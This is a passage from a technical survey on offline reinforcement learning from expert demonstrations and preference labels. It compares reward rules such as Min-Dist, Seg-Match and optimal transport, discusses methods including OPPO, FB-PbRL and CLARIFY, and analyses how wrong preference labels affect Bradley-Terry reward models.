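OTR, CLUE and RAPL each combine several design choices, so it is hard to tell which ones their success depends on. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) separate two of these choices: how to measure closeness and whether to account for timing. They compare four reward rules in the original state space.

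Two of the rules use optimal transport. One is OTR's, and the other, TemporalOT, only lets a state match demonstration states from around the same time. It also averages distances over a few consecutive steps. The other two rules need no transport plan. Min-Dist rewards a state by its distance to the nearest state anywhere in the demonstration:

$$r_{\min}(s_t) = -\min_{s^e \in \tau^e} \text{Dist}(s_t, s^e).$$

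Seg-Match divides the demonstration $\tau^e$ into as many consecutive pieces as the new trajectory has steps. At step $t$, it searches for the nearest state only in the piece for that step. If the demonstration is too short, it compares the remaining steps with the demonstration's final state. In the two-state example above, Min-Dist gives A1 and A2 rewards of −0.1 and −0.2, while Seg-Match gives −0.1 and −0.8.

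Dong and colleagues tested the rules offline on 23 D4RL datasets, with one demonstration each, and online on nine MetaWorld robot-arm tasks, with two each. Their main offline algorithms were IQL and ReBRAC, which penalises departures from recorded actions in both the policy and the value estimates. They also report results with TD3+BC, a simpler relative of ReBRAC. Online they used DrQ-v2, which learns from images.

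The table shows average scores. For MetaWorld these are success rates, and the Seg-Match figure there includes smoothing of the rewards over time.

| Setting | True reward | OTR's rule | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL | 78.8 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| Adroit, IQL | 18.5 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
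| Locomotion, ReBRAC (tuned) | 88.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Locomotion, TD3+BC | 75.9 | 70.1 | 71.9 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| MetaWorld, DrQ-v2 (online) | 20.8 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 0 |

With IQL, the simplest rule, Min-Dist, does about as well as the most elaborate ones. It averages 52.7 across all 23 datasets, compared with 51.5 for OTR's rule and 54.2 for the true reward. Six of the Adroit datasets add almost nothing to the comparison, because every method scored below 4 on them, even with the true reward. Min-Dist's best result is on AntMaze, where An and colleagues found the mismatch between recorded and simulated goals.

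The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of rule. On locomotion with IQL, switching from cosine to Euclidean distance raises OTR's rule from last place to first, at 77.6, and drops TemporalOT to last, at 73.4. The same switch raises Min-Dist from 87.0 to 96.2 on hopper medium-replay but lowers it from 70.8 to 50.0 on walker2d medium-replay. Dong and colleagues' totals for locomotion and AntMaze go up with Euclidean distance in five of eight cases, although they conclude that it generally does worse. Small differences between the rules are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

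The ReBRAC results weaken the claim that closeness to a demonstration can fully replace the true reward. All four rules score within a point of one another, but more than four points below the true reward. The gap looks smaller with IQL because IQL performs worse with the true reward than ReBRAC does. With TD3+BC, the two simple rules score lower than the transport rules, and Min-Dist scores 34.7 on hopper medium-replay, compared with 89.6 for OTR's rule. So closeness alone is often enough offline, but this depends on the learning algorithm.

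### Why timing matters more online

Min-Dist never succeeded in the online tasks, probably because the demonstration's starting position also counts as expert behaviour. An agent that stays where it started remains close to a demonstrated state and earns nearly the maximum reward at every step. Offline training keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, which usually includes movement, so the agent is less likely to stand still.

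Seg-Match avoids this problem because later steps have to resemble later parts of the demonstration. Dong and colleagues conclude that timing is essential online, but OTR's rule ignores order and still succeeded 43.5% of the time, probably because the transport plan has to use every part of the demonstration. If E1 and E2 are 0.6 apart and the agent stays at E1 for both steps, Min-Dist gives it the maximum reward of 0 each time, whereas optimal transport has to move half of the mass to E2, for a total reward of −0.3. A reward can discourage standing still by requiring either the right timing or full coverage of the demonstration.

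Accounting for timing also helps offline when there are more demonstrations. Using IQL, Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to 5, 10 and 20. The combined scores of Min-Dist and OTR's rule fell, while those of the two time-aware rules held up. The paper's explanation is that with many demonstrations, a state is more likely to lie close to some expert state from the wrong stage of the task. Lower demonstration quality may also contribute, since the demonstrations were the top trajectories in each dataset and adding more meant including worse ones. Luo and colleagues saw a slight improvement on locomotion from one to ten demonstrations, so the decline does not always occur.

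### When a simple distance is enough in theory

Dong and colleagues also derive a bound on how much better a policy trained on OTR's rewards can be than one trained on Min-Dist's. Let $R(s,a)$ be the optimal-transport reward for a state-action pair, averaged over all the trajectories that contain it. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of the pair's occurrences in the dataset where the two rules give different rewards, and write their weighted disagreement as $D = \rho\,(R - r_{\min})$. With high probability,

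$$J(\pi_{\text{OT}}) - J(\pi_{\min}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\min}}[D] - \alpha\,\text{Div}(\pi_{\min}, \pi_\beta)}{1-\gamma} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the data, $\text{Div}$ measures how far the new policy departs from it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty on that departure. Min-Dist is nearly as good as optimal transport if the right-hand side is small, which happens when $D$ is about as large on the recorded behaviour as on the behaviour that Min-Dist's policy chooses, or when the two rules barely differ.

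Dong and colleagues expect the bound to be small for very good data, where both rules give similar rewards near the demonstration, and for poor data, where the recorded behaviour receives little reward under optimal transport. Results on the three medium-replay datasets, which contain many early failures, fit this expectation. With IQL, Min-Dist averaged 66.7 on them, compared with 53.7 for OTR's rule.

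The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a finite number of states and actions. More importantly, $J$ is the return under the optimal-transport reward, so the bound concerns how well a policy follows the demonstration and would hold even if the demonstration failed at the task.

### One summary vector or many examples

Matching behaviour to individual examples can preserve different ways of doing a task well. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and an encoder places the two routes at −1 and 1. Their average is 0, which might be the latent for driving straight into the obstacle. A reward for closeness to the average would then be highest for the crash, while Min-Dist would reward either good route. CLUE's calibration avoids this by forcing both routes to the same point, and SARA's training also pulls groups of preferred segments together. Both methods depend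 on the encoder learning to ignore the difference between good routes without also ignoring the obstacle.

A summary vector has an advantage over Min-Dist when some of the examples are bad. Min-Dist gives full reward to any behaviour that copies a segment in the preferred set, even a bad one, but one bad segment among several hundred should have much less effect on a summary vector. This matters more for preferences than for demonstrations, because a bad segment can be preferred just because it was compared with a worse one.

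Summaries also take little compute to use, because each step needs only one comparison with the summary vector, however many examples went into it. With OTR's rule, Dong and colleagues took 48 minutes to label one AntMaze dataset against 20 demonstrations, while training IQL took 20 minutes.

Plain distances do so well offline that a learned latent representation should have to beat them to justify its use. It is unclear from the locomotion scores whether CLUE's does. CLUE's average of 79.4 is higher than Min-Dist's 75.5 but only slightly higher than Seg-Match's 78.7. Dong and colleagues also point out that CLUE had stronger demonstrations, needed more than one expert trajectory to train its encoder, and tuned its reward constant for each dataset. They suggest studying learned representations next.

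For preferences, RAPL is a partial test, because Tian and colleagues kept the reward rule fixed and changed only the representation. But they compared image encoders only with one another. A hopper's short state vector already includes its height, tilt and speed, so an encoder has much less irrelevant detail to remove from it than from an image.

SARA's three baselines, PT, PT+ADT and DPPO, all learn from preferences through a trained model, so beating them doesn't show that SARA's latent is better than a plain distance. A direct test would give Min-Dist the same preferred segments, reward each recorded step by its distance to the nearest preferred state, and run IQL with the same settings. Seg-Match would be harder to adapt because the preferred segments are short clips that can come from any part of an episode. The test would ideally try both cosine and Euclidean distance, since that choice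 made a large difference to the results of Dong and colleagues.

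## Searching for a preferred latent and acting on it

The methods so far turn closeness into rewards, and a separate algorithm such as IQL then uses the rewards to train a policy. Another option is to give the policy a latent as an extra input. The policy's behaviour then depends on the latent, so the preferences are needed only to choose which latent to use.

### Placing a latent with ranked pairs

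In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) search for a preferred latent and act on it using Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO). An encoder $I_\theta$ turns a trajectory $\tau$ into a latent $z$, usually of 16 numbers. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ chooses actions given the state and a latent. OPPO also learns a single latent, $z^*$, to represent an imagined trajectory that the labeller would prefer to any in the dataset.

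The encoder and the policy learn from all the recorded trajectories, with or without labels, through the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HIM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(I_\theta(\tau), I_\theta(\tau_z)\right) + \ell(\tau, \tau_z)\right],$$

where $\tau_z$ is the trajectory that the policy produces when it receives $z = I_\theta(\tau)$, and $\ell$ is a squared error. The first term compares latents and the second compares the trajectories themselves. Kang and colleagues note that minimising the second is enough in practice, so the policy simply learns to predict the recorded actions. Since the encoder has seen the whole trajectory, its latent can tell the policy how things will turn out. The latent of a fast run should make the policy run fast, and the latent of a fall should make it fall.

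The preferences place $z^*$. For each labelled pair, let $z^+$ be the latent of the preferred trajectory and $z^-$ the latent of the other. The preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\|z^* - z^+\| - \|z^* - z^-\| + m,\; 0\right)\right],$$

with a margin $m$ of 1. If $z^*$ is 3 away from the preferred trajectory and 3.5 away from the other, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the preferred trajectory is closer by at least 1. Training adjusts both $z^*$ and the encoder to reduce this loss. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{HIM}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$, where the last term keeps the encoder's latents from growing too long. After training, the policy receives $z^*$ at every step.

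### How well the policy does with $z^*$

Kang and colleagues tested OPPO on nine D4RL datasets for hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, with 50,000 scripted labels for each. The same policy scored 79.7 on average with $z^*$, 64.7 with the latent of the highest-return trajectory in the dataset, and 49.9 with the latent of the lowest-return one. $z^*$ did best on eight of the nine datasets and was 1.5 points behind on the other.

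They conclude that OPPO's behaviour is generally better than any trajectory in the dataset, but the experiment doesn't show this. Half of the halfcheetah medium-expert data comes from an expert, yet the policy scored only 48.3 when given the latent of the best trajectory, so it evidently failed to reproduce that trajectory. It scored 89.6 with $z^*$, which supports only the weaker claim that $z^*$ was a much better input for this policy. Scores with the latent of a single trajectory also vary widely, with standard deviations of about 25 points on four datasets. Comparing $z^*$ with the average latent of the ten best trajectories would have been a harder test.

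It is also unclear that $z^*$ represents expert behaviour. Kang and colleagues encoded an expert trajectory and compared its distance from $z^*$ with those of the recorded trajectories. On halfcheetah medium, the expert was closer than 99.9% of them. On walker2d medium-replay, it was closer than only 6.7% of them, though the policy scored 71.7, about as much as IQL with the true reward. On all the hopper and walker2d datasets, even the nearest recorded trajectory was over 70% as far from $z^*$ as the farthest one. The policy was therefore acting on a latent unlike those it had trained with.

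OPPO's average score of 79.7 is competitive with that of Decision Transformer, a similar reward-based policy that takes a target return as its extra input. Decision Transformer averaged 79.4 with the true reward and 75.9 with a Bradley-Terry reward. But OPPO used 50,000 labels, which is a large number. Cutting the number to 500 reduced its average on the three hopper datasets from 94.4 to 83.6, and its score on medium-replay fell from 88.9 to 68.5.

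With the human labels for hopper and walker2d, OPPO averaged 95.6, compared with 83.7 for IQL trained on Preference Transformer's rewards. It also led by 14 points on four robot-arm datasets. The two methods differ in their policy algorithms as well as in how they use the labels, and each OPPO score comes from only three runs. Oddly, OPPO scored higher on hopper medium-replay with 500 human labels (93.1) than with 50,000 scripted ones.

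OPPO has done much worse in tests by other researchers. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it on seven MetaWorld robot-arm tasks, with preferences labelled by a script that skipped pairs with similar returns. OPPO succeeded 6% of the time on average, compared with 34% for Preference Transformer and 87% for IQL with the true reward.

### An optimised latent or a summary of examples

SARA's $z_p^*$ is the encoder's output for the preferred segments, whereas OPPO's $z^*$ is a free vector that training can move anywhere. The two can be quite different. Suppose four trajectories have latents at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with higher positions better, and a labeller ranks each neighbouring pair correctly. The winners are at 1, 2 and 3, so their average is 2. This average is a poor guide to the labeller's preferences because it is also the latent of the loser in the last pair. OPPO's loss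 is zero only if $z^*$ is at 3 or beyond.

This is possible because OPPO keeps the pairs together. A mediocre trajectory that was preferred to a bad one pulls an average towards itself, but OPPO only requires $z^*$ to be closer to the mediocre trajectory than to the bad one. The disadvantage is that the loss is also zero at 100, where the policy has had no training. A summary of real examples is more likely to stay among those examples. SARA also has less need to go beyond its examples, because IQL can search for behaviour that earns more reward than the examples do.

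One of OPPO's ablations suggests that the search matters more than the latent space. Kang and colleagues stopped the preference loss from changing the encoder, so the labels could only move $z^*$. In plots of the latents, the grouping by return largely disappeared on eight of the nine datasets, but the average score fell only from 79.7 to 75.5.

### Counting future visits

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents FB-PbRL, a method whose encoder first learns from unlabelled recordings which states tend to follow which actions. The encoder doesn't need preferences for this, so the method uses them later.

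The basic quantity is the successor measure. For a policy $\pi$, a starting state and action, and a set $X$ of state-action pairs, it is the expected number of future visits to $X$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s, a, X) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\big((s_t, a_t) \in X\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

Imagine a robot that starts in room A, goes to room B, then to room C, and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted visits are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$ for C. If each step in C has a reward of 1 and nothing else has any, the value of starting in A is 8.1. If the only reward is 5 for being in B, the value is 4.5. The visit counts are the same in both cases, so changing the reward only requires a new weighted sum:

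$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s', a'} M^\pi\big(s, a, \{(s', a')\}\big)\, r(s', a').$$

A table of visits between all pairs of states would be impossibly large for a robot. The forward-backward method, on which FB-PbRL builds, approximates it with two networks. $F(s,a,z)$ describes where an action leads under the policy for task latent $z$, and $B(s',a')$ describes the place visited. Both output a vector of 50 or 100 numbers, and their inner product estimates the discounted visits relative to how often the pair appears in the dataset. Putting this product into the formula for $Q$ gives

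$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[B(s,a)\, r(s,a)\right].$$

The reward now enters only through $z$. Pre-training fits $F$, $B$ and a policy for many values of $z$, without any rewards or labels. Someone who later has a reward can compute its $z$ from a sample of scored steps and immediately use the matching policy.

### From preferences to a task latent

Preferences don't provide scores for individual steps, so Yang and colleagues have to find $z$ another way. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features in $B$, with weights $\psi$, so that $r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top \psi$. Substituting this into the formula for $z$ gives

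$$z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[B(s,a)B(s,a)^\top\right]\psi.$$

Pre-training includes a penalty that keeps the matrix in front of $\psi$ close to the identity matrix. Then $z \approx \psi$, and

$$r(s,a) \approx B(s,a)^\top z.$$

A step's reward is the inner product of its features and the task latent $z$. If the first feature measures forward speed and the second measures height, a $z$ of (1, 0) rewards speed and a $z$ of (0, 1) rewards height. Real features don't have such clear meanings, but the reward is calculated the same way.

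A segment's average reward is the inner product of $z$ with its average features. Write $u$ for the average features of the preferred segment in a pair and $v$ for those of the other. Putting the average rewards into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss for the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,z^\top v \,-\, z^\top u}\right)\right].$$

Yang and colleagues point out that this has the form of a contrastive loss, which pulls $z$ towards preferred segments and away from the others. $z$ is more accurately described as a very small reward model, with 50 or 100 weights instead of a whole network, though they say that the loss removes the need for a reward model. With the features frozen, the loss is convex in $z$, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their error bound for this case depends on how well the labelled pairs cover the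 features. For example, if the two segments in every pair have the same average height, the labels can't show whether height matters.

The assumption that rewards are weighted sums of the features holds only roughly. Yang and colleagues fitted such sums to the true rewards and describe the errors as extremely low. For cheetah walking, the mean squared error was 0.058, a typical error of 0.24 on a reward between 0 and 1. The error on the maze tasks was tiny, but rewards there are almost always zero, so always guessing zero would also do well.

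The implementation also replaces the inner product with a cosine, so the score no longer corresponds exactly to summed rewards. For example, if $z = (1, 0)$ and a two-step segment has features (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), its average reward is 0.2, but the cosine between $z$ and its average features is 0.45. A segment whose steps all have features (0.3, 0.95) has a higher average reward but a lower cosine (both are 0.3), so the two rules rank the segments differently.

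SARA's reward has a similar form, since it also compares a vector for the behaviour with a fixed vector for the preference. But SARA's reward depends on the history, while its $Q$ depends only on the present. FB-PbRL avoids this mismatch because the features in Yang and colleagues' experiments depend only on the current state.

### Fine-tuning and results

A search with frozen features can end at a $z$ far from the latents of any labelled segments. FB-PbRL therefore has a second stage that alternates between updating $z$ and retraining the networks. The preference loss changes both $z$ and $B$, while $F$, $B$ and the policy adapt to the current $z$ and no longer have to work for every possible task.

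Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. The recordings came from an agent that only looked for unfamiliar states, so they contain little skilled behaviour. There were 5 million steps for each type of robot, and each task had 2,000 scripted comparisons of 200-step segments. The baselines included LiRE, which learns rewards from ranked lists of segments, and OPRL, which selects pairs for labelling where the predictions of several reward models differ most. Another baseline, CLARIFY, by Mu and colleagues, aims to select pairs that are easier to judge.

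The table shows average returns over four tasks per domain, with a maximum of 1,000. The averages for OPPO and for search only on cheetah differ from the printed ones, which don't match the individual task scores.

| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | LiRE | OPRL | CLARIFY | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 313 | 276 | 272 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 232 | 254 | 249 | 533 | 763 |
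| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 379 | 631 | 603 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 24 | 102 | 337 | 318 | 69 | 571 |

The fine-tuned method performs much better in every domain, though it failed completely on one point-mass task, with a return of 6. The goal in that task was in a corner of the maze that rarely appears in the recordings.

Much of FB-PbRL's lead over the baselines seems to come from its forward-backward networks. Yang and colleagues also trained such networks with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which guided the last 2 million steps after 1 million steps of warm-up. This version averaged 537 on cheetah, 601 on walker and 714 on quadruped, closing about 70% of the gap between the best baseline and FB-PbRL on cheetah and walker, and nearly 40% on quadruped. The remaining gap may partly reflect FB-PbRL's longer training, which had 3 million steps of pre-training and another million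 of fine-tuning. Replacing FB-PbRL's contrastive loss with a margin loss like OPPO's had a smaller effect, lowering the averages by 6% to 11%, so OPPO's loss can't explain most of its poor results in the table. OPPO's policy imitates recorded trajectories, and probably few of these show good behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding a penalty that kept $z$ near the average latent of the preferred segments. It brought no improvement and sometimes seemed to restrict the search. The penalty was mild and used a plain average, so we can infer little from it about a learned summary such as SARA's, but the result doesn't support the idea that a searched latent needs to be anchored to the examples.

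FB-PbRL also did well with less information. In a second set of tests, the 2,000 pairs came from only 400 segments of 25 steps, or 10,000 steps. The other methods received true rewards for 10,000 steps and computed a task latent from them without further training. FB-PbRL had the highest average on cheetah and quadruped, but not on walker or point mass. Its fine-tuning stage gave it an advantage over the other methods. On quadruped, reducing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered its return by only about 10%.

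The drawback of FB-PbRL is that it takes more computing time than OPRL. For the four walker tasks together, it needed 18.5 hours of pre-training and 50 hours of fine-tuning, while OPRL needed 44 hours in total.

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL with wrong labels. By a noise ratio of 20%, its returns on quadruped had declined gradually but were still above those of every baseline. Its returns on walker changed little until the ratio reached 20%. Near 50%, returns dropped and FB-PbRL's advantage over DPPO shrank. The noise was milder than if every corrupted preference had been reversed, because some became ties instead. If reversals and ties were equally likely, a 20% ratio reversed only about a tenth of the clear preferences.

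The results with human labels are harder to interpret. FB-PbRL scored 70.2 on the Adroit pen-human dataset, compared with 76.3 for DPPO, and 89.0 on pen-cloned, compared with 75.1 for DPPO. But the labels contradicted the environment reward for 60% of the pen-human pairs and 55% of the pen-cloned pairs, which is worse than chance, so a policy can hardly have learned to earn that reward from these labels alone. The pen version of FB-PbRL also includes a term for copying recorded actions, which may explain much of its score. On a MetaWorld button-pressing task with 200 human labels, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as LiRE.

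### Other meanings of "contrastive"

Several other preference methods are contrastive in some sense, but they contrast different things. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), from Hejna and colleagues, scores a segment by the log-probabilities the policy gives to the actions recorded in that segment. It trains the policy so that the preferred segment scores higher, without a reward model or a $Q$ function.

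DPPO contrasts distances instead, comparing how closely the policy's actions match those in each of the two segments.

Learning to Discern (L2D) uses preferences to estimate the quality of demonstrations in a learned latent space. It discards the poor ones and trains the policy to imitate the rest.

CLARIFY's latents help to choose which pairs a labeller should see.

| Method | What the preferences train | A reward for each step? |
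|---|---|---|
| SARA | An encoder, which then summarises the preferred set | Yes, a cosine |
| OPPO | An encoder and a latent for the policy | No |
| FB-PbRL | A task latent and, in fine-tuning, the features | Yes, implicitly, as an inner product |
| CPL | The policy | No |
| DPPO | A preference predictor, which then guides the policy | No |
| L2D | A quality score for demonstrations | No |
| CLARIFY | An encoder for choosing questions and a separate reward model | Yes, from the reward model |

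CLARIFY addresses a practical problem: people often can't say which of two similar segments is better, and a skipped question wastes their time. Mu and colleagues train an encoder with two losses based on earlier answers. The ambiguity loss moves the two segments of a pair apart if the labeller could choose between them and together if the labeller skipped the question. The quadrilateral loss takes two answered pairs at a time:

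$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|w_1 - w_2\| + \|l_1 - l_2\| - \|w_1 - l_2\| - \|w_2 - l_1\|\right].$$

Here $w_1$ and $l_1$ are the latents of the winner and loser in the first pair, and $w_2$ and $l_2$ are those in the second. The loss falls when the two winners are close together, the two losers are close together, and each winner is far from the other pair's loser. As in SARA, segments that were never compared with each other can therefore affect each other's latents.

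CLARIFY chooses new questions based on how often labellers could answer earlier ones at each latent distance. It favours pairs at distances where clear answers were more common than skipped questions, and among these it picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. A Bradley-Terry reward model then learns from the answers, and IQL trains the policy. On a dial-turning task, choosing only the pairs most likely to get clear answers gave a success rate of 61%, compared with 78% for CLARIFY's method. Mu and colleagues suggest that those questions were too alike.

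The experiments tested CLARIFY on seven MetaWorld tasks and two locomotion tasks, with preference labels from a script that skipped pairs whose returns were close. In the setting with fewer skips, CLARIFY did best on all nine tasks. Its average success rate on MetaWorld was 58%, compared with 46% for OPRL. On the dial task, the script could label 76% of CLARIFY's pairs but only 32% of OPRL's.

In a small test where the researchers themselves provided the labels, CLARIFY's policy earned an average return of 421 on a walking task, while OPRL's earned 266. Each method had three runs with 100 labels per run. But on Yang and colleagues' exploratory recordings, CLARIFY scored slightly below OPRL in all four domains.

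## What wrong labels do to each kind of reward

CLARIFY avoids asking people about pairs they can't judge, but a clear answer can still be wrong. Rajaram and colleagues designed SARA with such errors in mind. They argue that the preferred segments, taken as a set, still share recognisable patterns even if some were labelled preferred by mistake. A Bradley-Terry model is instead fitted to each comparison separately, including the wrong ones.

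### How often labellers err

Rajaram and colleagues describe label error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic and cite 25% disagreement among labellers as evidence. Both figures come from research on language models, and neither is a measured error rate.

The range goes back to Sun and colleagues, who chose it for a simulation. Their labeller was a program that treated an existing reward model as the truth. When the true rewards of two responses differed by $\Delta r$, it picked the better one with probability

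$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta r}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable labeller. Six values of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 produced error rates from 38% down to 5%. Sun and colleagues say that these rates are in line with realistic human labelling and cite three earlier papers, but they had no human labellers of their own.

The formula also implies that a labeller's error rate depends on the pairs being compared, because responses of similar quality are harder to rank. In one example, the quality of the responses follows a normal distribution and the labeller gets about 33% of the pairs wrong. If the quality were twice as spread out, the same labeller would get 22% wrong.

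For the 25% figure, Rajaram and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback by Dubois and colleagues, and work on reward models by Coste and colleagues. A 25% disagreement rate between labellers does not mean that 25% of labels are wrong. If two labellers make independent mistakes at a rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs, so the error rate would be about 15%. It would be higher if labellers tended to make the same mistakes, and lower if some of them had different preferences.

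For the control tasks, the closest measure of labelling error is the share of human labels that contradict the environment reward, which was over half in the two pen datasets that Yang and colleagues checked. These contradictions aren't necessarily errors, since the labellers may have been judging something the simulator's reward leaves out, so we don't know how often people mislabel hoppers and walkers. Researchers get around this by reversing a chosen share of the labels at random, which adds to any errors already there. If 5% of the human labels were already wrong, reversing 20% of all the labels would bring the total to 23%.

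### How hard a wrong label pulls

Let $\Delta$ be the total reward that a Bradley-Terry model gives the better segment in a pair, minus the total it gives the worse one. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ if the label is right and $\log(1+e^{\Delta})$ if it is wrong. The slope of the loss determines how hard each label pulls on the gap:

$$\text{right label: } \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong label: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

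A right label widens the gap $\Delta$, and a wrong label narrows it. At $\Delta = 0$ their pulls are equal. At $\Delta = 3$ the right label has a pull of 0.047 and the wrong one has a pull of 0.953, about 20 times as much. The ratio of the wrong label's pull to the right label's is $e^{\Delta}$, so it grows as the model separates the pair better.

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the model has a gap of 3 on every pair, the wrong labels supply over 80% of the total pull in training. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) points out that reversing one label reverses the direction in which training moves the reward for that pair.

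But neither pull can exceed 1, so one wrong label can't outweigh many right ones. If a dataset contains many nearly identical pairs and 20% of them have the wrong label, the pulls balance when $e^{\Delta} = 4$, a gap of about 1.39. The model underestimates how much better the good segment is but still ranks it first.

### What more data can repair

The same holds for random reversals in general. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, by van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), covers the problem of sorting items into two classes when each label has the same chance of being reversed. If a label would be positive with probability $\eta$ and the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the observed label is positive with probability

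$$\bar\eta = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon.$$

A segment that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 74% when 20% of the labels are wrong and 58% when 40% are wrong. It still wins more often than it loses at any error rate below 50%.

Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model learns the same classification from noisy labels as from clean ones. This holds for any standard loss, including the logistic loss that Bradley-Terry models use. However, flexible models need more data. Restricting the model to a weighted sum of features reduces this need but can remove the guarantee. Long and Servedio constructed a dataset on which such a model, trained with a standard convex loss, does no better than guessing, however small the fraction of wrong labels.

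A recent experiment with plenty of data fits this theory. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had a different label from the noiseless version. The results still followed the scaling trend that the paper had derived and seen with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons, and the paper suggests that the noise needs the extra ones to average out.

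The hopper, walker and kitchen datasets have only 100 or 500 labelled pairs, and most segments appear in only one pair. A flexible network can therefore fit each pair separately. No nearly identical, correctly labelled pair offsets a wrong label, so the network can learn the reversed order. Much of the harm from random errors thus comes from having too few labels for the size of the network.

More data doesn't fix every effect of wrong labels. Suppose segment A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then beats C 98.8% of the time. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the observed rates are 74%, 74% and 79%. Rewards that fit the first two rates predict 89% for the third, so no set of rewards fits all three. The fitted rewards still rank the segments correctly, but the gaps between them are distorted, which matters when IQL adds up rewards.

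The model can allow for wrong labels by predicting $(1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$ instead of the usual Bradley-Terry probability $P$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the pull of a wrong label at a gap of 3 falls from 0.95 to 0.12, and the rewards for A, B and C fit the noisy rates exactly. This method needs an estimate of $\varepsilon$ and works only if the errors are random. It would be a useful baseline for SARA because it changes only how the Bradley-Terry model treats errors.

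### Why an average resists wrong labels

Averaging avoids much of this problem. Let $\mu_p$ be the average of some feature among truly better segments and $\mu_n$ its average among truly worse ones. Reversing a label moves the worse segment of the pair into the preferred set and the better one into the non-preferred set. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the expected averages are

$$\tilde\mu_p = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_p + \varepsilon\mu_n, \qquad \tilde\mu_n = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_n + \varepsilon\mu_p,$$

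and the gap between them is

$$\tilde\mu_p - \tilde\mu_n = (1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_p - \mu_n).$$

Wrong labels shrink the gap between the two sets' averages by the same factor in every feature, so the gap keeps its direction. The smaller gap is harder to detect, however, because chance differences between the two sets don't shrink with it.

A feature might have a true gap of half a standard deviation between the two sets, with 100 segments in each. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 0.14 standard deviations.

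| Label error rate | Expected gap (standard deviations) | Expected gap (standard errors) | Chance of the wrong sign | Segments per set needed for 3.5 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.02% | 100 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.7% | 280 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 24% | 2,500 |

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the average still almost always points in the right direction. At 40%, it points in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, and restoring the original precision takes 25 times as many segments. So on small datasets, averaging can work at moderate error rates but not at very high ones.

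Van Rooyen and colleagues derive the same kind of average from the theory of losses. They show that, up to scaling and shifting, only one convex loss is robust to randomly reversed labels even when the model is simple. They call it the unhinged loss. If $v$ is the model's score for an item, the loss is $1 - v$ for a positive item and $1 + v$ for a negative one. Its slope with respect to $v$ has size 1 for every label, whether the label is right or wrong and however confident the model is. When the two classes are the same size, the best weights point along the difference between their averages.

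They also prove that other standard losses approach this solution under strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. This is because the Bradley-Terry pulls above are equal when the gap is near zero, so a Bradley-Terry model that never separates any pair very far treats right and wrong labels almost alike. Heavier regularisation might therefore give an ordinary reward model some of the resistance to wrong labels that SARA gets from sets.

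### Why SARA is not a plain average

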